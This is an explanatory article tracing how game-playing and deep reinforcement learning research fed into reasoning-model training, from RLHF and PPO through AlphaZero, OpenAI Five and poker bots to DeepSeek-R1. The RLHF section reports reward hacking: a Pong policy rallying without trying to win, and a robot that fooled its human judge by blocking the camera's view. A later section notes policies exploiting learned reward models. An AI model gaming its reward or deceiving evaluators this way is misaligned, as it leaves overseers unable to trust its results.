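# Game-playing and deep reinforcement learning researchers in the leadership of reasoning-model work

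## The claim, and the training methods it refers to

A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn a reward become more likely. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind followed shortly after, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025). Before reasoning models, RL's best-known successes were in games, with DeepMind's AlphaGo in Go and OpenAI Five in the video game Dota 2.

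A common account therefore credits reasoning models to people who had taught machines to play Go, poker and Dota 2, rather than to the teams that had trained chatbots on human preferences. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview from around the time of o1's release, is typical. It describes combining language models with "AlphaGo-style deep reinforcement learning" as a holy grail for many labs, and it calls Brown, who had worked on poker programs, a legend of the field. Deep RL is RL in which the learning system is a large neural network. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* also set o1 beside AlphaGo as an RL breakthrough. But the other two guests on the podcast fit the account badly. Lightman had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to get language models to do mathematics, and Akkaya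 had joined the company to work on robots.

The account combines three claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that researchers with a game-playing background led the work on reasoning models. The second is that techniques from games made the models possible. The third is that the labs changed the goals of their largest training runs, and the role of safety staff in them, because of these leaders' background.

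The claim about people is stronger if credit lists and first-hand accounts show that those in leading roles had earlier published work on games, rather than coming from language modelling, mathematics or robotics. Many careers are mixed, so a simple count of names is less informative than it looks. Jerry Tworek ran OpenAI's reasoning-models team and belonged to the core group behind o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. His farewell note, which NDTV Profit's *'Hard To Do At OpenAl'* (2026) reprinted, lists RL on robots, early coding models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT before reasoning. Going by that list, he is both a deep RL researcher and a language-model researcher, but not a games researcher. Treating deep RL and games as one category will therefore give a higher count than keeping them separate.

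The best evidence for the claim about methods would be a published recipe for a reasoning model that depends on a technique researchers developed in games, such as search (examining possible continuations before acting) or self-play (training against copies of oneself), and that performs worse without it. A recipe that works without any such technique would count against the claim. Brown told Sequoia Capital that Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to focus its search on promising branches, suited Go but did not work in poker. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, the contrast is that tree search gives AlphaGo a better move to imitate at every turn, while simple RL on a language model has to work out which of 100,000 or more tokens led to the right answer. This is evidence against a direct transfer of AlphaGo's machinery,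 but reasoning-model work may still have drawn on games research for general RL algorithms and the habit of giving a system time to think.

The claim about priorities is the hardest to test, because it is about causes. Evidence for it would be a dated change in targets or staffing that followed a change of leadership and did not occur at labs whose leaders had other backgrounds. The claim would be weaker if every lab made the same change, or if there were a plainer explanation, such as the commercial value of code. Public statements by the leaders help only a little. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That is evidence of what he believed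 in 2026, but it does not show who chose the targets of a training run two years earlier, or why.

### Pre-training, post-training and reinforcement learning

Language models begin with pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous quantity of text. For example, training raises the probability that the model will continue "The capital of Bhutan is" with "Thimphu". A model trained only in this way has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. If a user types a question, it may continue with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

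Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Its simplest form is imitation. A contractor writes a response to a prompt, such as one asking for a story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach, and the developers train the model to produce similar text.

RL learns from a score instead of from examples to copy, as imitation does. In the Atari game Pong, the policy (the part of the system that chooses the next action) moves a paddle up or down. The algorithm makes the moves in a rally more likely if the rally won a point and less likely if it lost one. Many algorithms also train a value function, which estimates the eventual outcome from the current position, so that a move gets credit for doing better than expected and not merely for being part of a game that went well. When RL is applied to a language model, the model is the policy and each token is an action.

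### Rewards from human preferences

Pong has a built-in score, but there is none for writing a story about a bear or for a robot scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the egg as one of its examples when introducing this problem. Recent successes of reinforcement learning (RL), including AlphaGo, had come in domains with a well-specified reward. The team, three researchers from OpenAI and three from DeepMind, wanted to extend RL to tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Their solution became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

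It runs as a loop. The policy acts, and a person looks at two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better. A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to give scores that would predict such choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

With scores of 2 and 1, that comes to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. An ordinary RL algorithm then updates the policy to increase this predicted reward. The new behaviour provides new clips, and the process repeats.

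Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true score from the system. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the method beat the RL algorithm it was compared with, apparently because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. It never got beyond the first level of Q\*bert. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which the simulator had no score for. OpenAI's post on the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that the company's staff spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a clumsier flip.

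Both organisations also reported failures, which are still relevant. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that when people stopped giving feedback early in training, a Pong player learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win. They called this reward hacking, because the policy had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look to the human judge as if it were holding the object.

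The post describes the project as the work of OpenAI's safety team, in collaboration with DeepMind's. So the method behind the preference-trained chatbots began as deep RL work by safety researchers, on the standard deep RL test-beds of the time. This complicates any account that treats RL researchers and preference-training researchers as separate groups.

The 2017 experiments used two existing algorithms to update the policy. A month later five OpenAI researchers published the one that later RLHF work at the company relied on. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, started from a practical problem: when a simple RL algorithm takes several learning steps on the same batch of experience, it often changes the policy so much that performance collapses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the damage. Let r be the probability of an action under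 the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" holds r between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose some action 10% of the time. If the action turned out well, the objective rewards the algorithm for raising that figure to 12% and gives nothing more for going further.

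The researchers tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at 0.2, it averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping averaged −0.39, though one task where it did far worse than random lowered that average considerably. The researchers then ran PPO on 49 Atari games. It won 30 of them on average reward over the whole of training, but on performance at the end of training an older algorithm, ACER, won 28 games to PPO's 19. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, quotes a post in which OpenAI said PPO had become its default RL algorithm.

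InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, brought the two pieces together on a large language model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pre-trained model of 2020. They first trained it to imitate human-written answers, using about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Each ranking yields many pairs (nine answers give 36), and on these pairs the team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters, using the same comparison rule as the 2017 work. In the final stage the model answered 31,000 further prompts with no human involved, the reward model scored each complete answer, and PPO updated the policy. From the score the team subtracted a penalty,

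β × log( probability of the answer under the new policy / probability under the imitation-trained model ),

which grows as the model drifts away from its starting point. The coefficient β sets how strict it is. The purpose was to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, much as the Pong player had done.

Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. But the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model was trained on noisy data.

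Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, and to that extent preference training did have its own people. But InstructGPT, the company's best-known preference-trained model by 2022, was already a product of deep RL. Its learning algorithm came from colleagues who had tested it on Atari games and simulated robots, and John Schulman co-wrote both the paper on the algorithm and the InstructGPT paper.

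### Verifiable rewards, chain of thought and test-time compute

Both lines of work use RL, but one difference between them is the source of the reward. A verifiable reward comes from a check. For the question "What is 17 × 24?", a program compares the model's final answer with 408 and gives 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. No contractor ranks answers and there is no reward model to exploit, although a badly written check can also be exploited. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, describes the training in plain terms as strengthening the network's connections when it gets an answer right, weakening them when it gets one wrong, and repeating this billions of times.

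Such checks are most useful where an answer is hard to find and easy to verify. Brown gave Sequoia Capital the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which may take an hour to solve and a moment to check. The bear story has no equivalent quick check. OpenAI published little about o1's training, so how far the model relied on such checks is partly guesswork. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers suspected human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning played a role, and pointed to a 2023 paper in which OpenAI researchers had trained models on the steps of a solution.

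A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. For the multiplication above, it might be "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and together they make 408." In 2022, users got this text by asking for it in the prompt. With o1, OpenAI applied RL to the chain itself. Lightman told Sequoia Capital that he changed his mind about the approach after a model trained this way outscored every special-purpose system he and his colleagues had built for mathematics. He was also persuaded by seeing the model write that something was wrong when it got stuck, then go back to look for another route. He had doubted that a system that only predicts one token after another would ever do this.

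Test-time compute is the computation a model spends while answering, rather than during training. Brown said in the same interview that more thinking time helps with a Sudoku but not with naming the capital of Bhutan. He compared this with AlphaGo, which took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than the top human players when it had to move at once. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of o1, reported that the model's results improved both with more RL and with more time spent thinking. Increasing the thinking time was inexpensive at first, because a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a cent, according to Brown (2026) in *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture. He then discussed his years of building poker programs. He is well placed to see the connection between that work and reasoning models, but he is also describing his own career with hindsight.

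### Timeline

- 2016: DeepMind researchers publish AlphaGo in *Nature*.
- June 2017: OpenAI and DeepMind researchers train game-playing and robotic systems on human preferences.
- July 2017: OpenAI researchers publish PPO.
- 2020: OpenAI publishes GPT-3.
- March 2022: OpenAI's Alignment team publishes the InstructGPT paper.
- Mid-2023: An OpenAI project called RLSlow produces the first results that convince its leaders they can scale up the training of reasoning models, as Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls.
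- 12 September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview, a date given in Papernotes' *OpenAI o1*.
- 2025: An OpenAI team with a core of three researchers extends thinking time from seconds to hours for mathematical olympiad problems, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.
- January 2026: Tworek announces that he is leaving OpenAI.
- August 2026: OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for deployment, with its largest planned RL run still on hold, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).
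- 1 October 2026: After a further pause, OpenAI resumes RL training of its most advanced models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

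## How the game-playing systems learned and searched

DeepMind's AlphaGo, OpenAI Five, and the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus all beat leading professionals between 2016 and 2019. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built the poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University. All three groups used self-play. AlphaGo and the poker programs also searched before acting, whereas OpenAI Five acted without searching. OpenAI also had a smaller theorem-proving project, first published in 2020, that combined search with a language model.

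### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

A Go player usually has hundreds of legal moves, so a program cannot follow up every one. Chess programs had handled a similar problem with evaluation rules that experts wrote by hand. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules of this kind that worked for Go, and programs had to learn from games instead. AlphaGo, which beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from databases of human games and then from self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used self-play alone. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the human games got AlphaGo started, but that deep RL researchers came to see human data as an impurity. He thinks this is partly why, for a while, few people outside OpenAI noticed the potential of pre-training on text.

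Silver, Hubert and colleagues generalized AlphaGo Zero into an algorithm called AlphaZero (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). They trained it separately on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, each time starting from random play and the rules of the game.

AlphaZero has one neural network with two outputs. Given a position, the network produces a probability p for each move, which is the policy, and a single number v between −1 and 1, which is its estimate of the final result. The program could play by simply taking the move with the highest probability. Instead it uses the network to guide Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeats these steps many times before each move:

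1. The program starts at the current position and moves down the tree of positions it has already examined, choosing a move at each one by a selection rule.
2. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates p and v there.
3. The program includes v in the running average for every move along the path (reversing the sign for the opponent's moves) and adds one to each move's visit count.

When the search ends, the program chooses its actual move according to the visit counts. The selection rule favours moves with a high average value, a high probability under the network, and few visits so far. A standard formula for it is

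score = Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and C sets how much the search explores. Suppose C is 1 and the program has made 16 visits, divided among three moves:

| Move | P | Visits (n) | Average value (Q) | Exploration bonus | Score |
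|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The program tries B next because it has explored B so little, even though the network ranked A higher and A has the better average. If the new position has a v of 0.45, B's average rises to 0.15 and the program will try B again, but if v is −0.35, B's average falls to −0.05 and the program goes back to A.

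Search also provides the training data. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game using MCTS, and records for each position the search's visit proportions, π, and the eventual result of the game, z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result, v. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's proportions. The third penalizes large values of the network's parameters, θ.

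Suppose the search in the example ends after 100 visits, with 30 to A, 65 to B and 5 to C. The network had given them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the second term is 1.05. It would fall to 0.79 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly, so training raises the probability of B.

The share of visits the search gives each move is usually a better guide than the network's first guess because the search considers positions several moves further on. Once the network has learned from these shares, the next search starts from a better guess, makes fewer visits to poor moves and evaluates positions more accurately, so the shares improve again. Improvement isn't guaranteed at every position, since a bad value estimate can lead to worse choices. But the actual results of games gradually correct the estimates, because the rules determine those results independently of the network.

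DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, to generate AlphaZero's games and 64 newer TPUs to train the network. In chess, the program passed Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It ran on four TPUs and examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues varied the thinking time and found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did. AlphaZero's strength came from search both in training, where search produced the moves that the network learned to imitate, and in play, where it improved on the network's choices.

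### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a structure in each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) described OpenAI Five, the company's system for playing the game. A typical game lasts 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions, compared with around 150 moves in Go. Each decision has between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, compared with about 250 in Go, and each team sees only the part of the map near its own units and buildings.

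OpenAI Five chose its actions without searching ahead. At each step, its network took in about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game and gave a probability for each action. The system then drew one action at random according to those probabilities. A separate copy of the network controlled each of the team's five heroes. Any planning had to happen inside the network, which had about 159 million parameters.

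The team trained this network with PPO, the first algorithm they considered that showed any progress in learning. PPO's clipping is designed to cap the gain from making a good action more likely, but not the loss from making a bad action more likely. For example, if updates have made an action with an advantage of −1 1.5 times as likely as before, and the clipping limit is 1.2, the objective counts the full −1.5 rather than −1.2, because PPO takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped values. Schulman and colleagues call this a pessimistic bound.

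PPO also needs an estimate of each action's advantage. The final result of a 20,000-step game is little help in judging any one action, so OpenAI Five's network learned a value function as well as a policy. In simplified form, if the estimated value of the game rises from 0.50 to 0.55 after an action, the action has an advantage of 0.05. The team used generalized advantage estimation, which combines such changes over many later steps and gives the more distant ones less weight. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes combining PPO with a learned value function as ordinary practice.

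In addition to the reward for winning, team members who knew the game gave points for things such as collecting resources, and subtracted the points earned by the other side. Berner and colleagues report that these extra signals were important for successful training. The current policy played against itself in 80% of games and against older versions in the other 20%.

Training ran from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, with interruptions, and included 180 days of actual training. It used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The network was 20 times larger than AlphaGo's and took 25 times as long to train. The game's publisher kept changing the rules, once just eight days before the most important match. The team could not practically start again after each change, so they developed ways to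 carry an old network's skills over into a modified one, which they did more than twenty times.

On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, but without them the win rate is still about 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. The game was restricted to 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written code, not the network, made some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items.

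Berner and colleagues concluded that the key ingredient in OpenAI Five was scaling up existing RL systems. The case for this is fairly strong, since PPO was two years old and the network was a well-known type. But the experiments were so expensive that the researchers settled many details, including some large ones, without fully testing the alternatives. OpenAI Five is good evidence that a system could reach the top level in a long, complicated game without search, but the researchers had no version with search to compare, so it is unclear how much search would have added.

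The lead authors are hard to identify because the author list is alphabetical. It includes Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who are also credited in OpenAI's work on theorem proving.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Poker players cannot see one another's cards, but they can learn from one another's betting. Opponents soon learn to fold against a player who bets only with strong hands and to call one who bluffs all the time, so a good strategy mixes actions in the right proportions. In two-player poker, researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. If the rules favour neither side, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

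Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm presented in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), approximated such a strategy with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a form of self-play that begins with random choices. The program simulates a hand, then reviews one player's decisions and calculates what each alternative would have earned. Suppose folding would have earned 0 chips, calling 30 and raising 90, and the current strategy picks each a third of the time. The average is 40. CFR keeps a running total for each action, called its regret, and adds the action's difference from this average: −40 for folding, −10 for calling and +50 for raising. The next time this situation comes up, the program will raise more often. The simulated opponent is also learning, and will start to call raises with better hands, which reduces what raising earns. Over many hands, the average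 of all the strategies the program has used approaches an equilibrium.

The two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for this procedure. Brown and Sandholm therefore simplified the game, for example by treating a bet of $101 like one of $100 and grouping similar hands together. They called the solution to the simplified game a blueprint. Libratus followed the blueprint early in a hand. From the third of the four betting rounds, or earlier if the rest of the game was small enough, it used search to work out a more detailed strategy for the situation it was in.

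The kind of search that works in Go fails in poker because the value of a position depends on the program's whole strategy, not only on the move that led there. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019). If a program looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will play the equilibrium strategy of choosing each option a third of the time, every option has a value of zero, and the program may always play rock. A real opponent would notice and always play paper.

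Libratus avoided this mistake by giving the imagined opponent a choice in each search. With each possible hand, the opponent could either play on against the new strategy or accept the result the blueprint would have given them. The new strategy therefore had to be roughly as good as the blueprint, or better, against every hand.

Tests against an earlier program, Baby Tartanian8, give the best measure of what search added to Libratus. Brown and Sandholm report results in thousandths of a big blind, a compulsory bet, per hand. The blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15, close to a draw, while Libratus with the full search won by 63 ± 28. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals and won by 147. Two years earlier, according to Brown's Stanford slides, the group's program Claudico had lost to four professionals by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands, or 91 on the same scale.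 The blueprint and the search both changed between these two matches, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of search.

At a TED AI conference soon after the release of o1, Brown said that 20 seconds of thinking per hand improved a poker bot as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer, VentureBeat reported. He had increased the size of his models by a factor of 100 in the first three years of his doctorate, so the estimate must extrapolate well beyond anything he had built. The scaling comparison in his Stanford slides comes from a medium-sized version of poker, not the full game. The hosts of Latent Space used a smaller figure, 1,000 to 10,000 times, when they discussed test-time compute with him. The Libratus tests support Brown's claim that more thinking time improves play, but the multiple is best treated as a rough estimate from one game.

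Pluribus extended the approach to six-player poker, where playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing, so Brown and Sandholm aimed simply to beat strong humans. Its search allowed each player still in the hand to continue with the blueprint strategy or with a version of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided strategy, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, would do badly against at least one of these four. Over 10,000 hands with five professionals at the table, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.028), though the size of its advantage is uncertain.

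Pluribus needed surprisingly little computing power. Its blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. During play it ran on two ordinary processors and searched for between 1 and 33 seconds at a time. AlphaGo had used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips against Lee Sedol. Libratus had used about 15 million core-hours to compute its strategies and 1,400 cores during play, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

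The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus stored strategies for groups of similar situations and did not use a neural network to choose actions, so they were not deep RL systems. Calling Brown a deep RL researcher because of them uses the term loosely. He and Sandholm were also sceptical of what self-play had achieved in video games. In a note to the Pluribus paper, they observed that people had learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II systems with experience, and suggested this might be because the training methods did not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium.

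### Cicero

Brown moved to Meta, where he helped build Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language before they move. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of human players, and the podcast No Priors dates its success to November 2022. It had a language model for the conversation and a separate planning system. Brown told Latent Space that the planner chose concrete actions and the developers conditioned the language model on them, so that its messages served the plan. He recalled that many AI safety researchers liked this design because it made the system easier to interpret and control.

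Cicero combined language and planning in one program, but its planning was still specific to Diplomacy. In a February 2023 interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR*, Brown said that the methods for using extra computation in poker and Go had always been fairly specific to the game. He called a general way of doing this for language models a big open question. The interview took place more than a year and a half before o1 came out, so it is better evidence of how he saw the problem at the time than his later recollections are.

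### Theorem proving at OpenAI

A formal proof is written so precisely that a computer program can check every step. Like the rules of Go, this provides an automatic and reliable way to tell success from failure. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-f, a language model that proposed proof steps for a checker to accept or reject. The researchers also trained a value function over several rounds to estimate which unfinished proofs were worth pursuing. GPT-f achieved the best result up to that time on Metamath, a large library of formal proofs. The paper attributes this partly to pre-training, which AlphaZero did not use, and partly to the repeated training of the value function.

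The GPT-f paper's acknowledgments credit Sidor and Pachocki, who both worked on the Dota 2 project, among five colleagues who inspired many of its ideas. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, read drafts. Some of the same people at OpenAI therefore had a part in both game-playing and mathematical reasoning with language models as early as 2020. The acknowledgments do not specify which ideas came from whom. OpenAI Five did not use search, so it was not the source of GPT-f's proof search.

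*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) extended this work with expert iteration, which alternates proof search with learning. The model searches for proofs of a collection of statements, the checker confirms which attempts are correct, and the model trains on those proofs. The improved model then searches again and can prove some statements that were previously too hard. With the same total compute, expert iteration did far better than search alone. Much as in AlphaZero, search finds something better than the model's first guess, and training makes the model more likely to produce it next time.

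Mathematics, unlike Go, has no opponent. In Go, self-play automatically gives the program an opponent of its own strength. A theorem prover that faces a statement far beyond its ability has no obvious way to produce an easier one to practise on, and learns nothing from failing. The researchers therefore supplied statements of widely varying difficulty. The model began with those it could prove and moved on to harder ones, without needing human-written proofs of them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof later also combined RL with formal proof.

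### How the approaches compare

Among the game programs, OpenAI Five and Pluribus differed most in how much they relied on training and on search. OpenAI spent ten months training its system to act immediately, while Pluribus started with a blueprint strategy that cost $144 to compute and did much of its computation during play. The results do not show which approach is better, because the games are so different. Pluribus made only a few decisions per hand and could search for several seconds before each, but OpenAI Five had to act more than seven times a second. AlphaZero relied heavily on both training and search, as did the theorem provers, which started from a language model already trained on human text.

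| System | Source of reward | Self-play | Search | Training compute | Compute at play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Result of the game | Yes | MCTS, in training and play | 5,000 TPUs generating games and 64 training the network, for 700,000 steps | 4 TPUs, one minute a move in matches |
| OpenAI Five | Winning, plus points for resources and other progress | Yes, 20% of games against older versions | None | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days over 10 months | One pass through the network per hero for each action |
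| Libratus | Chips won | Yes, by CFR | Yes, mainly in later betting rounds | About 15 million core-hours | 1,400 cores |
| Pluribus | Chips won | Yes, by CFR | Yes, mostly after the first betting round | 12,400 core-hours, about $144 | 28 cores, 1 to 33 seconds a search |
| GPT-f and the 2022 prover | Proof checker | No | Proof search, in training and use | Pre-training of a language model, then rounds of search and learning | A new proof search for each statement |

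## What reasoning-model training took from games and what it did not

OpenAI has not published the method it used to train o1. Jerry Tworek said at the model's release that it used a completely new optimization algorithm, but gave no details. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published four months later by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, is the closest thing to a public recipe. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, by RL alone, starting from a pre-trained model. It trained a second, R1, in several stages that also included worked examples and preference training, so R1-Zero is the better test of what reasoning RL needs.

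### Reinforcement learning on chains of thought

Both models used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A training step for R1-Zero went as follows:

1. The system took 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, each with a known answer or a set of tests.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer began with a chain of thought, and could run to 32,768 tokens (later 65,536).
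3. A program checked the final answers and gave 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. It gave a separate reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags.
4. The algorithm scored each answer against the other answers to the same question.
5. It then updated the model to make the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse answers less likely.

The score in step 4 is the advantage:

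advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model answers "What is 17 × 24?" eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantage of a correct answer would be +2.65 if only one of the eight were right, and +0.38 if seven were. The algorithm therefore reinforces correct answers most strongly when the model rarely produces them.

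If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (In practice, a small constant keeps the formula from dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.) OpenAI's theorem provers had the same difficulty with statements far beyond their ability. A larger group makes it more likely that at least one answer to a hard question succeeds. GRPO usually draws many more samples per question than earlier methods did, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

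Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, the algorithm reinforces the mistake along with the correction. This crude way of assigning credit works only because the model produces so many answers. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps.

The rest of GRPO comes from PPO, including the rule that limits how far one update can move the policy. DeepSeek applied that rule loosely in the first RL stage of R1, setting the limit ε to 10, compared with 0.2 in the version that did best in PPO's original tests. The objective therefore kept rewarding increases in a token's probability until the token was eleven times as likely as before. GRPO also penalizes drift from a reference model, as InstructGPT did, but DeepSeek gave the penalty a coefficient of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. R1-Zero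 had no reward model to exploit, and it needed to move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. It used them to train R1 for general helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, and found that using them for longer risked reward hacking.

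### Which parts came from games

| | AlphaZero | OpenAI Five | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random play | Random play | Language model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Reward | Result of the game | Result, plus points for progress | Correct final answer, plus format |
| How the policy learns | Imitates its own search | PPO | GRPO |
| Learned value function | Yes | Yes | No |
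| Self-play | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tree search | Yes | No | No |
| Use of extra thinking time | Searches more positions | None | Writes a longer chain of thought |

R1-Zero's training had more in common with OpenAI Five's than with that of AlphaGo, the system people usually compare reasoning models with. Both R1-Zero and OpenAI Five used policy-gradient RL, which raises or lowers the probability of the actions the policy took according to how well they turned out. AlphaZero's network instead learned to copy the moves selected by a search. R1-Zero resembles AlphaZero in its use of thinking time, which OpenAI Five could not vary.

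The benefit of thinking time did carry over from games, but mainly to models that had learned how to use it. DeepSeek gave the model no reward for length, yet R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer as its accuracy rose. On a set of 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and used 8,793 thinking tokens on average, with fewer than 7,000 on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to reason in this way, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Giving GPT-4o more computation by taking the most common of 16 answers hardly helped, even though the 16 answers together used more tokens than R1 did. GPT-4o started each answer from scratch, so it could not use one to correct mistakes in another.

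GRPO replaces the learned value function used in game-playing systems with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek gives two reasons for the change. A value function for a language model is usually another network of about the same size, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to predict from a partial answer whether the full answer will be correct, and a reasoning model may later retract what it has written.

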